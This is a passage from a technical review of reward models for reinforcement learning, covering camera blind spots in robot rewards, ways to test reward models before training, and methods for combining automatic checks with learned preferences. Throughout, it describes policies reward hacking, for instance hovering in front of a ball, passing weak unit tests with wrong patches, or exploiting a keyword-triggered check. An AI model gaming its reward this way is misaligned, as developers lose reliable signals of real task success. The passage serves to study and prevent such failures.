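A single image gives little information about depth, so a claw hovering well in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a claw around it. Hovering is much easier than grasping, because the robot doesn't have to judge distance, make contact or close its fingers at the right moment. Suppose an untrained policy grasps the ball in 2% of attempts and hovers in front of it in another 10%, and the judge accepts both. Then 83% of the rewarded attempts are false, and training mostly teaches the robot to hover. More judgements from the same camera would not correct this.

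The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A second camera is a more general remedy. Krack and colleagues used two views for this reason, one of them from the gripper. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested five evaluators with a separate input for each camera. All five did better with a partly blocked main view and two other cameras than with a clear main view alone. An evaluator that received all the views tiled into one picture did not improve.

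A designer can also reward the robot for keeping the object in sight. *Grasp Anything* (2024) did this to make objects easier to track, giving the visible share of the target a weight of 20, compared with 50 for completing the task. This reward discourages the robot from hovering in front of the object, but it would also penalise it for reaching into a cupboard.

Ideally, a reward model would indicate when a camera view shows too little to judge an attempt. None of the 27 evaluators could do this, although more than a third of the single camera views in the benchmark did not show enough to judge the task fully. When a view showed nothing relevant, most of the evaluators that compared two frames still reported progress. Training would also need a rule for unscored attempts. If these counted as average, a policy that usually failed could increase its reward by keeping its actions out of the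 camera's view.

### Many robots, contact and real hardware

No reward model yet works equally well across robots. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error of 22 models, but its error ranged from 0.10 points on one set of videos to 1.39 on another, which showed two arms handling a towel. The test used task descriptions that were not in the training data, but every source of test videos had also supplied training videos, so the test did not measure how well the model works on new robots. A stronger test would withhold all data on one robot from the reward model's training, then use the model to train a policy on that robot. It would be progress if, without new labels, the policy did about as well as one trained on human judgement.

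Video also does not show most of what happens on contact. A firm grip and one that is about to slip can look the same, and Krack and colleagues report that their model cannot identify the frame in which an object slips. This matters because a policy can use painful force, as the itch-scratching policy described earlier did. Robots can carry force and touch sensors, but there are no such readings in the internet videos that help reward models recognise many tasks. Researchers could test a remedy on pairs of attempts that look alike on camera but differ in measured force. A reward model that uses only video would do no better than chance on these pairs.

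On real robots, a person watching usually substitutes for a true reward, but the camera angle that fools the model may also fool the person. Some tasks allow a separate measurement that the reward model never receives. For example, a sensor on each drawer could record how far it opened, which would show when the model scored a closed drawer as open or when the robot opened the wrong drawer. There is no such simple sensor for folding a towel or wiping a table. People could inspect the result in person after each attempt, which avoids the camera's blind spots but requires the kind of labour that learned rewards are meant to replace.

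## Testing a reward model before training against it

The only full test of a reward model is to train a policy against it and see how the policy behaves. This takes a lot of compute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) needed 156 training runs to compare 13 reward models on four small policies, with three runs for each pairing.

Even training a policy on a reward model and checking how it behaves can give a misleading picture of the reward model's quality. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a good reward fails this test if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad reward can pass. Suppose a user ranks three destinations A, B, C, but the reward model has learned the order A, C, B. The policy correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last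 choice. Pan and colleagues add that the algorithm, the data and the sampling settings all affect the result, so a better policy isn't proof of a better reward.

### Ranking accuracy

Most developers start with ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which the reward model gives the best answer the highest score. It requires only labelled answers and takes minutes to compute. Scores on *RewardBench* (2024) and *RewardBench 2* (2025) are not comparable, because the first pairs one good answer with one bad one, while the second mostly sets one good answer against three bad ones. Guessing gives 50% in the first format and 25% in the second. A reward model that won each comparison 80% of the time, independently, would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 51% of the time.

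How well a benchmark score predicts results depends on how the developer will use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, so it only has to rank answers that the policy already produces. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores are a strong guide for this use. For reinforcement learning, it describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and advises developers to copy the training recipe of a top-ranked model instead of downloading the model. Other studies give less support for relying on scores. The rankings in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) correlate at only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that had almost equal accuracy but opposite effects on the policy.

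### Why some errors matter more than others

Ranking accuracy counts every error equally. Shang and colleagues studied which answers gain probability during training, using a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and answers that have no features in common. In this setting, training changes each answer's logit (the number from which the policy calculates its probability) at a rate of

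push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose two reward models each rank 90% of test pairs correctly. Model A's errors all involve a kind of bad answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. Model B's errors involve the policy's most common kind of bad answer, which makes up 40% of its output. If each model scores its overrated answers one point above the average, the push towards them at the start of training is 0.0001 under model A and 0.4 under model B, a 4,000-fold difference despite equal test accuracy.

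Model A's error may become harmful as training continues. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare answers barely affect the policy, but the longer training lasts, the rarer the answers must be for the proof to apply. According to the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, if the rare answer scores one point more than every other answer and β is 0.1, long training could raise its share of the policy's output from 0.01% to about 69%.

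Some reward model errors have little effect on training, even when they affect common answers. If an answer scores below the policy's average, training makes it less likely, and it makes little difference whether the score is slightly or far too low. The exception is the best answer, which training should make more likely.

Rewarding a middling answer can, surprisingly, hold the policy back from learning the best one. In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A middling answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad answers each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15%. The push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average starts at 0, so the push is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on the middling one. The middling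 answer gains so much faster that the best answer's probability falls at first. Once the policy almost always gives the middling answer, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is then very rare and only about 0.2 above average, so the push on it is close to zero.

If the reward model wrongly gives the middling answer −1, the average drops to −0.9, the push on the best answer rises to 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the push on the middling answer becomes −0.05. The policy then moves directly to the best answer, so the mistaken reward trains it faster than the true one. The reverse error, giving a common bad answer a middling score, can slow the policy's progress even though the best answer still scores highest.

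Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. But the guaranteed delay grows slowly as the best answer gets rarer. Ignoring constants, training on the true reward is guaranteed to be only about three times as slow when the best answer starts with a probability of one in a million. The result also depends on the answers being unrelated. When the middling answer resembles the best one, learning it can help the model learn the best one, and a middling reward may even be necessary. Real answers usually resemble one another, so the theory identifies a risk without showing how common it is.

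### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the average for the policy's own answers to that prompt. Suppose the policy's answers average 2.0, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make the rejected answer less likely anyway. They estimate the average from ten sampled answers per prompt, which takes far less compute than a training run.

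To test the measure, they trained each policy against each of the 13 reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference reward. The table shows rank correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in reference reward, calculated from the rounded scores in the paper. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the policy's gain.

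| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy did at least as well as ordinary accuracy in every row, but it was never a good predictor. With 13 reward models, unrelated rankings often correlate at 0.3 or −0.3 by chance, so most of these differences are weak evidence. The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best one for both Llama policies. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22% of the best available gain, compared with 16% when choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

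Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains from training much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. ArmoRM relabelled the preferences in both sets, so the difference must come from the prompts and answers. Of the 13 reward models, the one with the lowest score on the public leaderboard (30.6) produced the second-largest gain for the 3B Llama policy, and the one with the highest (84.1) produced the second-smallest. The lowest-scoring model also did better with GPT-4 as the judge, which preferred the trained policy to the original in 77% of comparisons, compared with 68% for the highest-scoring model. These results cast doubt on whether a reward model needs a high benchmark score to improve a policy.

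The right reward model also depends on the policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the pairs from the training prompts correctly. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any reward model (0.28), but training the 1B Llama policy against it lowered that policy's reference reward by 1.95. The GPT-4 judge rated the trained Llama policy above its starting version less than 1% of the time. No single accuracy figure could have predicted both results. The 0.83 correlation reported earlier for RoboReward came from comparing versions of one reward model, which is much easier than comparing different reward models.

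### When partial credit holds a policy back

An automatic check can also leave a policy stuck at mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues added two requirements to each of 4,000 prompts, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the policy already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the requirements were about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work. Even in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward did better, the policy learned both requirements in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest, because it sometimes produced too few fully correct answers to learn from. With other pairs of requirements, the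 policy learned both from partial credit even though one started out much easier.

A developer can estimate the risk beforehand by sampling answers and counting how many meet each requirement and how many meet both. If almost none meet both, partial credit may be the only usable signal at first. Shang and colleagues cite work in which switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing during training worked better than using all-or-nothing throughout.

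### Comparing two reward functions directly

In a simulator, a developer may have a true reward to compare with the learned one. The numerical difference between the two doesn't show whether they would train the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by 100 can make the difference large without changing which actions are best. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same act differ very little but train opposite behaviour.

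Potential-based shaping, the safe form of bonus described earlier, also changes the numbers without changing the best policy. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses from a potential Φ add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies keep the same ranking.

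Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, removes shaping before it compares two rewards. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping has lowered every reward for leaving state s by 2, the first term falls by 2, but so does the average that the formula subtracts, and the change disappears. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

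A small EPIC distance limits how much true reward the policy can lose by optimising the learned reward, even in an environment with different dynamics. But the limit is proportional to 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ is 0.99, and it grows if the test data covers the policy's behaviour poorly. In practice, the limit may therefore allow a very large loss.

EPIC also needs scores for events that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Nothing like this appears in a learned reward's training data, so the score it gives is arbitrary. The paper's own measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states. DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC in two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robot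 arm, but it has no proven limit on the loss.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, provide a stronger guarantee. A standard version of their measure adjusts each reward by using V, the future reward expected under some fixed policy, as the potential:

E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. This distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the distance is small, no policy change that raises the learned reward can lose more than a small share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, whereas a large distance means that some such change loses a large share. EPIC doesn't provide either guarantee in this form. Its bound on the loss depends on the size of the reward's numbers, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn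 almost the same, and it can report a difference between rewards that rank every policy identically.

In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the distance measures EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with the reward actually lost, while STARC had a correlation of 0.86. STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still put the four rewards tested in the expected order of distance from the true reward, so they were useful for ranking candidates but not for deciding whether one was good enough.

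For a language model that earns one score per complete answer, shaping amounts to adding a constant for each prompt, so comparing two reward models means comparing how they score different answers to the same prompt. Because nobody has the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting the largest group. But models trained on similar preference data often share errors, as the earlier results on ensembles showed. Shang and colleagues also object that two rewards that rank all policies identically may train a policy at very different speeds.

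### Feedback that fits several rewards

A reward model can fit its feedback perfectly and still be wrong, because other rewards would fit the same feedback equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards each kind of feedback cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data.

Demonstrations of optimal behaviour are among the least informative kinds of data about a reward function. Comparisons reveal more, and noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A's reward is one point higher under the Bradley–Terry model, but if they always choose A, the difference could be any size. The size matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone prefers a full recovery to a partial one, and a partial one to none. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0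 fit that order, and so do 10, 1 and 0. A treatment with equal chances of full recovery and none scores 5 under both. A treatment that guarantees partial recovery scores 9 under the first and 1 under the second, so it is the better choice only under the first.

The ambiguity is usually harmless if the policy will act in the environment that produced the feedback, but it can matter if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes equally often. Rewards of 0 and 2 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so no demonstration can distinguish the two pairs. If the action always leads to the first outcome after deployment, its reward is 0 under the first pair and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the consequences of actions change, a reward learned from such feedback could take any value.

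### Low average error and bad policies

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a reward that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy, because optimisation favours overrated answers, as described earlier. Suppose a reward model scores 9,990 of 10,000 possible answers correctly and overrates the other ten by five points. Its average error is only 0.005 points, but a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce mostly those ten answers.

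A reward model with the best possible fit can also produce a terrible policy if it misrepresents what people were judging. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this with a three-state example. The policy starts in a neutral state and can try to reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step but which leads to a large reward. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten and the large reward is 10 points, the best policy averages 0.75 points per step.

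If people rate states by their prospects, the stepping stone looks good to them because the payoff comes next. The reward function that best fits these ratings is high on the stepping stone, so the policy stays there forever and loses 1 point of true reward per step. More ratings of the same kind would not fix this.

### Seeing what a reward model responds to

Inspecting a reward model can reveal faults that no test set covers. For rewards in games and robotics, one approach is to remove the shaping from the learned reward. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), Jenner and Gleave looked for a simpler reward that is equivalent to the learned one. A learned reward for a maze may give a different number in every square, but removing the shaping might show that only the exit matters. This helps little with a language model scored once per answer, because the only shaping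 to remove is a constant.

Developers can also examine the reward model's internal features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) passes a reward model's internal activity through a network that splits it into many features, few of which are active at once. The score is a weighted sum of these features, so a developer can see which ones raised it and change their weights. The features' names are people's interpretations. Developers can test a name by changing the feature and checking whether the score changes as the name implies, as the 2026 work on neurons linked to five known biases did.

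Developers can also search for the outputs that score highest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially. The models tended to overrate common words, and their rankings changed with the wording of the question. A 2026 follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced some of the differences to the underlying language model. Reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about human connection, even when they were trained in the same way on the same preferences.

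An exhaustive search is possible only for very short answers. For longer ones, a guided search such as REFORM, described earlier, can find some errors but cannot show that none remain.

### A testing procedure

A developer choosing between several reward models could proceed as follows:

1. Take about 500 prompts from the training set, sample ten answers to each from the starting policy, and have experts or a stronger judge label them.
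2. Measure accuracy separately for each known kind of fault. Compare the average score of each kind with that of the answers it competes with, since a fault that scores higher is likely to spread.
3. Search for overrated answers, and have people read the highest-scoring ones without seeing the scores.
4. Train the actual policy briefly against the two or three best candidates, with several seeds, and judge the results with a reference that played no part in the selection.
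5. Repeat the first three steps on the trained policies' answers.

Steps 1 to 3 cannot find faults that nobody thought to label, or faults in answers that neither the starting policy nor the search produces. Step 4 can find such faults, but a short run may end before the policy discovers them. The reference may also share the reward model's errors. A pass applies only to the policy tested, as the InternLM result shows. The experiments behind harm-aware accuracy used policies of at most three billion parameters.

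Progress would mean finding a measure, calculated before training, that correlates at 0.8 or more with the gains of trained policies. The test should include at least 50 reward models from unrelated families, and policies larger than those used to design the measure. People should judge the gains, because a reference reward model may overrate policies trained against reward models that resemble it.

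## Combining automatic checks with learned preferences

Automatic checks are consistent and take little compute, but they don't reward a clear explanation and, as noted earlier, they fully reward a correct answer reached through invented reasoning. A learned preference, such as a reward model's score, covers clarity, tone and judgement, but a policy can exploit it. Using both is an obvious remedy, but the two will sometimes conflict, and how the developer combines them determines which one the policy follows.

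### How often checks are wrong

Checks on mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. When the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted any answer that was off by one. Policies don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the figures are not error rates in training.

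Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collect error rates for answer checkers from 58 studies. On average, rule-based checkers reject 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. AI judges that compare an answer with a reference tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

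Unit tests often accept wrong programs because they cover only some of what a program should do. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the old ones, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Tests in training data have the same fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 rewarded attempts, or 6.5%. On a newer benchmark, the same audit confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models.

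### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

If a check's errors are random, they weaken the reward without changing its direction:

average reward for correct answers − average reward for wrong answers = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A check that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones gives correct answers an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy still learns to prefer correct answers, but more slowly. This supports the view in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that training tolerates erroneous rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model trained with the reward reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so this tolerance varies between models.

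Errors that a policy can trigger are far more harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a check that rewards any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% when the word was "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean check. A low error rate before training therefore gives little reassurance, since the policy may find the few answers that the check wrongly rewards and repeat them.

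### Choosing the reward by task

The simplest combination uses automatic checks where they exist and learned rewards elsewhere. Some developers avoid learned rewards altogether. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the model's reinforcement-learning data has a programmatic check, so the developers did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

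*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and rubrics with a generative reward model for the rest. Its developers have stopped training scalar reward models. They now train a separate specialist for each domain and distil the specialists into one model, whereas before they ran reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. This way, they don't have to balance the different rewards within a single training run. The policy also serves as the generative reward model and is trained for both jobs. The developers call the resulting scores highly robust, but a policy that grades its own answers may also fail to detect its own mistakes.

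In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared rewards by training Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts per run, varying only the prompts and the reward. In the table, MATH500 and AIME are mathematics tests, and AIME is much harder. The chat score is a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by an AI model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
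| Maths, check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Half maths with check, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

Choosing the reward by task gave the best MATH500 score, but using the reward model for both halves gave a better chat score. More surprisingly, training on chat prompts alone, without reference answers, nearly matched the check on MATH500. This may reflect the model more than the reward, since some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards, as described earlier. None of the eight main configurations tested for this effect. The runs also lasted only 60 iterations, which may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit the reward model.

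If a developer uses automatic checks for some tasks and learned preferences for the rest, a wrong answer can still beat a correct one on the tasks without checks. A clear solution also earns the same reward as a muddled one on the tasks with checks. To reward both correctness and clarity, the developer has to apply both signals to the same answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* cites VerIF, which does this for instruction following by pairing code checks with a language model's judgement.

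### Adding the two scores

Suppose a policy writes six answers to one problem. Answers A, B and C are correct, and a reward model scores them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Answers D, E and F are wrong and score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The reward model therefore likes D best, although it is wrong. A weighted sum gives each answer

reward = α × check + (1 − α) × preference score

where the check is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 0.2, D scores 0.72, which beats B at 0.68 and C at 0.44. In general, a wrong answer wins if its lead in preference score is larger than α / (1 − α), which is 0.25 here. When preference scores lie between 0 and 1, no lead can exceed 1, so the check needs more than half the weight to guarantee that every correct answer beats every wrong one. Many reward models have no fixed range, and then no weight guarantees it.

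In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learns to predict what an agent will observe after it acts. An AI judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25. Some of the data also have an automatic check worth 0 or 25, and the developers combine the two scores by giving the judge 90% of the weight and the check 10%. They describe the check as an objective anchor that reduces reward hacking. But passing it adds only 2.5 points to the combined score, while one extra point on each of three criteria adds 2.7, so a prediction that fails the check can score higher than one that passes.

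Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how a reward that sums several terms can fail during training. The reward for an agent that answered questions by searching a text collection added a correctness score to a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse.

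Programs computed all five terms, so this case shows that adding rewards can cause problems even without a learned preference. The size of the drop is uncertain because the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset.

A sum can also work well when the learned reward supports the task. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot with

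reward at each step = environment reward + λ × learned human reward

The environment gave a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. For the human reward, annotators compared 350 pairs of routes and gave reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. Because comparisons only determine how whole routes score relative to each other, training also discouraged large or abruptly changing rewards at individual steps.

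With λ at 0.2, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of trials, compared with 67.5% for the environment reward alone. The test covered only four scenes. Because the baseline had no human reward, the comparison does not show how much the reasons contributed. The learned reward favoured keeping clear of obstacles, which also helped the robot complete its task. The choice of λ would be riskier with a preference that competes with success, such as one for shorter routes close to obstacles.

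### Paying for other qualities only when the answer is correct

With a gate, an answer receives the preference score only if it passes the check. In the six-answer example, adding this gated score to the check's score gives A, B and C rewards of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3, while D, E and F get 0. A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one only if the check makes a mistake.

Verma used a smooth version of this gate to repair the search agent:

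reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. The bonus and penalties are multiplied by 0 when F1 is 0, by 0.31 when it is 0.5, and by 0.73 when it is 1. Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. Removing the bonus and penalties altogether led to a different collapse, in which the agent made many useless searches.

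Partial credit weakens the guarantee. For example, a half-right answer with a net bonus of 1 scores 0.81, while a fully correct one with a net penalty of 0.3 scores 0.78. A developer can avoid this by keeping the extra terms small or by opening the gate only for fully correct answers, but a strict gate provides no signal when every answer is wrong. If the policy almost never succeeds, Verma recommends adding partial credit or fine-tuning on examples first.

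*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict gate with changing the reward weights. The researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under the limit. The policies learned to write short answers first, which is much easier than writing correct ones. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. When the gate gave the length reward only for correct answers, the model's AIME accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

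### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds the rewards together and then normalises the total within each group of answers. This can hide how much better one answer is than another. In a group of two answers where one passes no checks, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or two.

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, so passing two checks counts for twice as much as passing one. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Over five runs on a task that required calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. In the mathematics experiment, GDPO with the gated length reward reached 57.7% on AIME with 12.3% of answers over the length limit, improving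 on GRPO in both respects. Verma, who calls GDPO "the per-channel idea that failed", had less success with it.

When one of the rewards is a learned preference, separate normalisation can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. In the six-answer example, the check scores become +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The preference scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the 0.9 for D, a wrong answer, becomes +1.4, and the 0.3 for C, a correct one, becomes −1. Before the batch rescaling, D's total is 0.4 and C's is 0, even though an equally weighted sum of the original scores would have put C ahead.

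This normalisation discards the size of the differences, so D would still beat C if all the preference scores were ten times closer together and its lead were only 0.06.

### Ranking answers with the check first

Another way to avoid problems of scale is to use only the order of the answers. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so their rankings are more reliable than the sizes of their scores. GOPO gives the answer ranked ρ in a group of G answers

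advantage = 2 − (ρ − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

For six answers, the advantages are 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2 and −2, a gap of 0.8 between neighbouring ranks. In a summarisation task, GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and an AI judge rated the two policies about equal. But the gap is the same whether two neighbouring answers have almost identical scores or very different ones, so training can favour one of two nearly equal answers because of noise.

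GOPO does not account for a check separately, so the wrong answer with the highest preference score gets the full advantage of 2. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by ranking answers by the check first and using preference scores only to order answers with the same verdict. Answers that tie on both share their average rank. The table compares the methods on the six answers. The weighted-sum column shows rewards before normalisation, the GDPO column leaves out the batch rescaling, and the last two columns show advantages.

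| Answer | Check | Preference | Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | GDPO | GOPO | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | Correct | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C | Correct | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| D | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| E | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.40 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| F | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.16 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With G3PO, training makes D less likely and C more likely, although the reward model strongly prefers D. The reward model's preferences still have an effect, since A's likelihood increases more than C's.

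Pronesti and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter policies in three fields, using process reward models for the preference scores. On medical reasoning, G3PO averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO using the check alone. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, G3PO averaged 59.5%, compared with 57.7% for GRPO. A specialised method that checks individual steps of the assessment reached 60.8%, but it works only where a program can check those steps.

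On seven mathematics tests, G3PO averaged 42.1%. The best weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on the check, averaged 39.5%, an equally weighted sum 37.5%, and GDPO 37.6%. Pronesti and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving the check strict priority. This is open to doubt because, by their own condition for weighted sums, a sum with 80% of the weight on the check also puts every correct answer above every wrong one when preference scores are between 0 and 1, yet it did worse than G3PO.

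The spacing between answers may matter more than their order. With 80% of the weight on the check, A, B and C score 0.96, 0.92 and 0.86, so training hardly distinguishes between them, whereas G3PO gives them advantages of 2, 1.2 and 0.4. The mathematics results come from a single run per method, so some of the difference could be chance. A comparison with a gate, which also ranks correct answers highest, would help separate the effects of order and spacing.

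G3PO limits the damage from exploiting the preference score but does not stop it. When Pronesti and colleagues trained with G3PO for three times as long, the average preference score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers nearly doubled in length, while accuracy fell by 0.5 points. When they used GRPO on the sum of the two rewards, the preference score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

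The method also stops protecting correctness when every answer in a group is wrong, because it then ranks the answers by preference alone and gives the best-liked one an advantage of 2. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight independent answers per group, all eight will be wrong in about 66% of groups. A developer could skip those groups, but the policy would then learn nothing from them.

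### Setting the priority when the check is unreliable

Giving the check strict priority passes its errors on in full. If the check wrongly rejects answer A because of a stray full stop, A's advantage under G3PO falls from 2 to −0.4, below that of D, which is wrong but has a slightly higher preference score. If the check instead accepts D by mistake, D gets an advantage of 2 and training favours it over every correct answer. A weighted sum lets the preference score partly offset such errors, but it also lets that score override a correct check.

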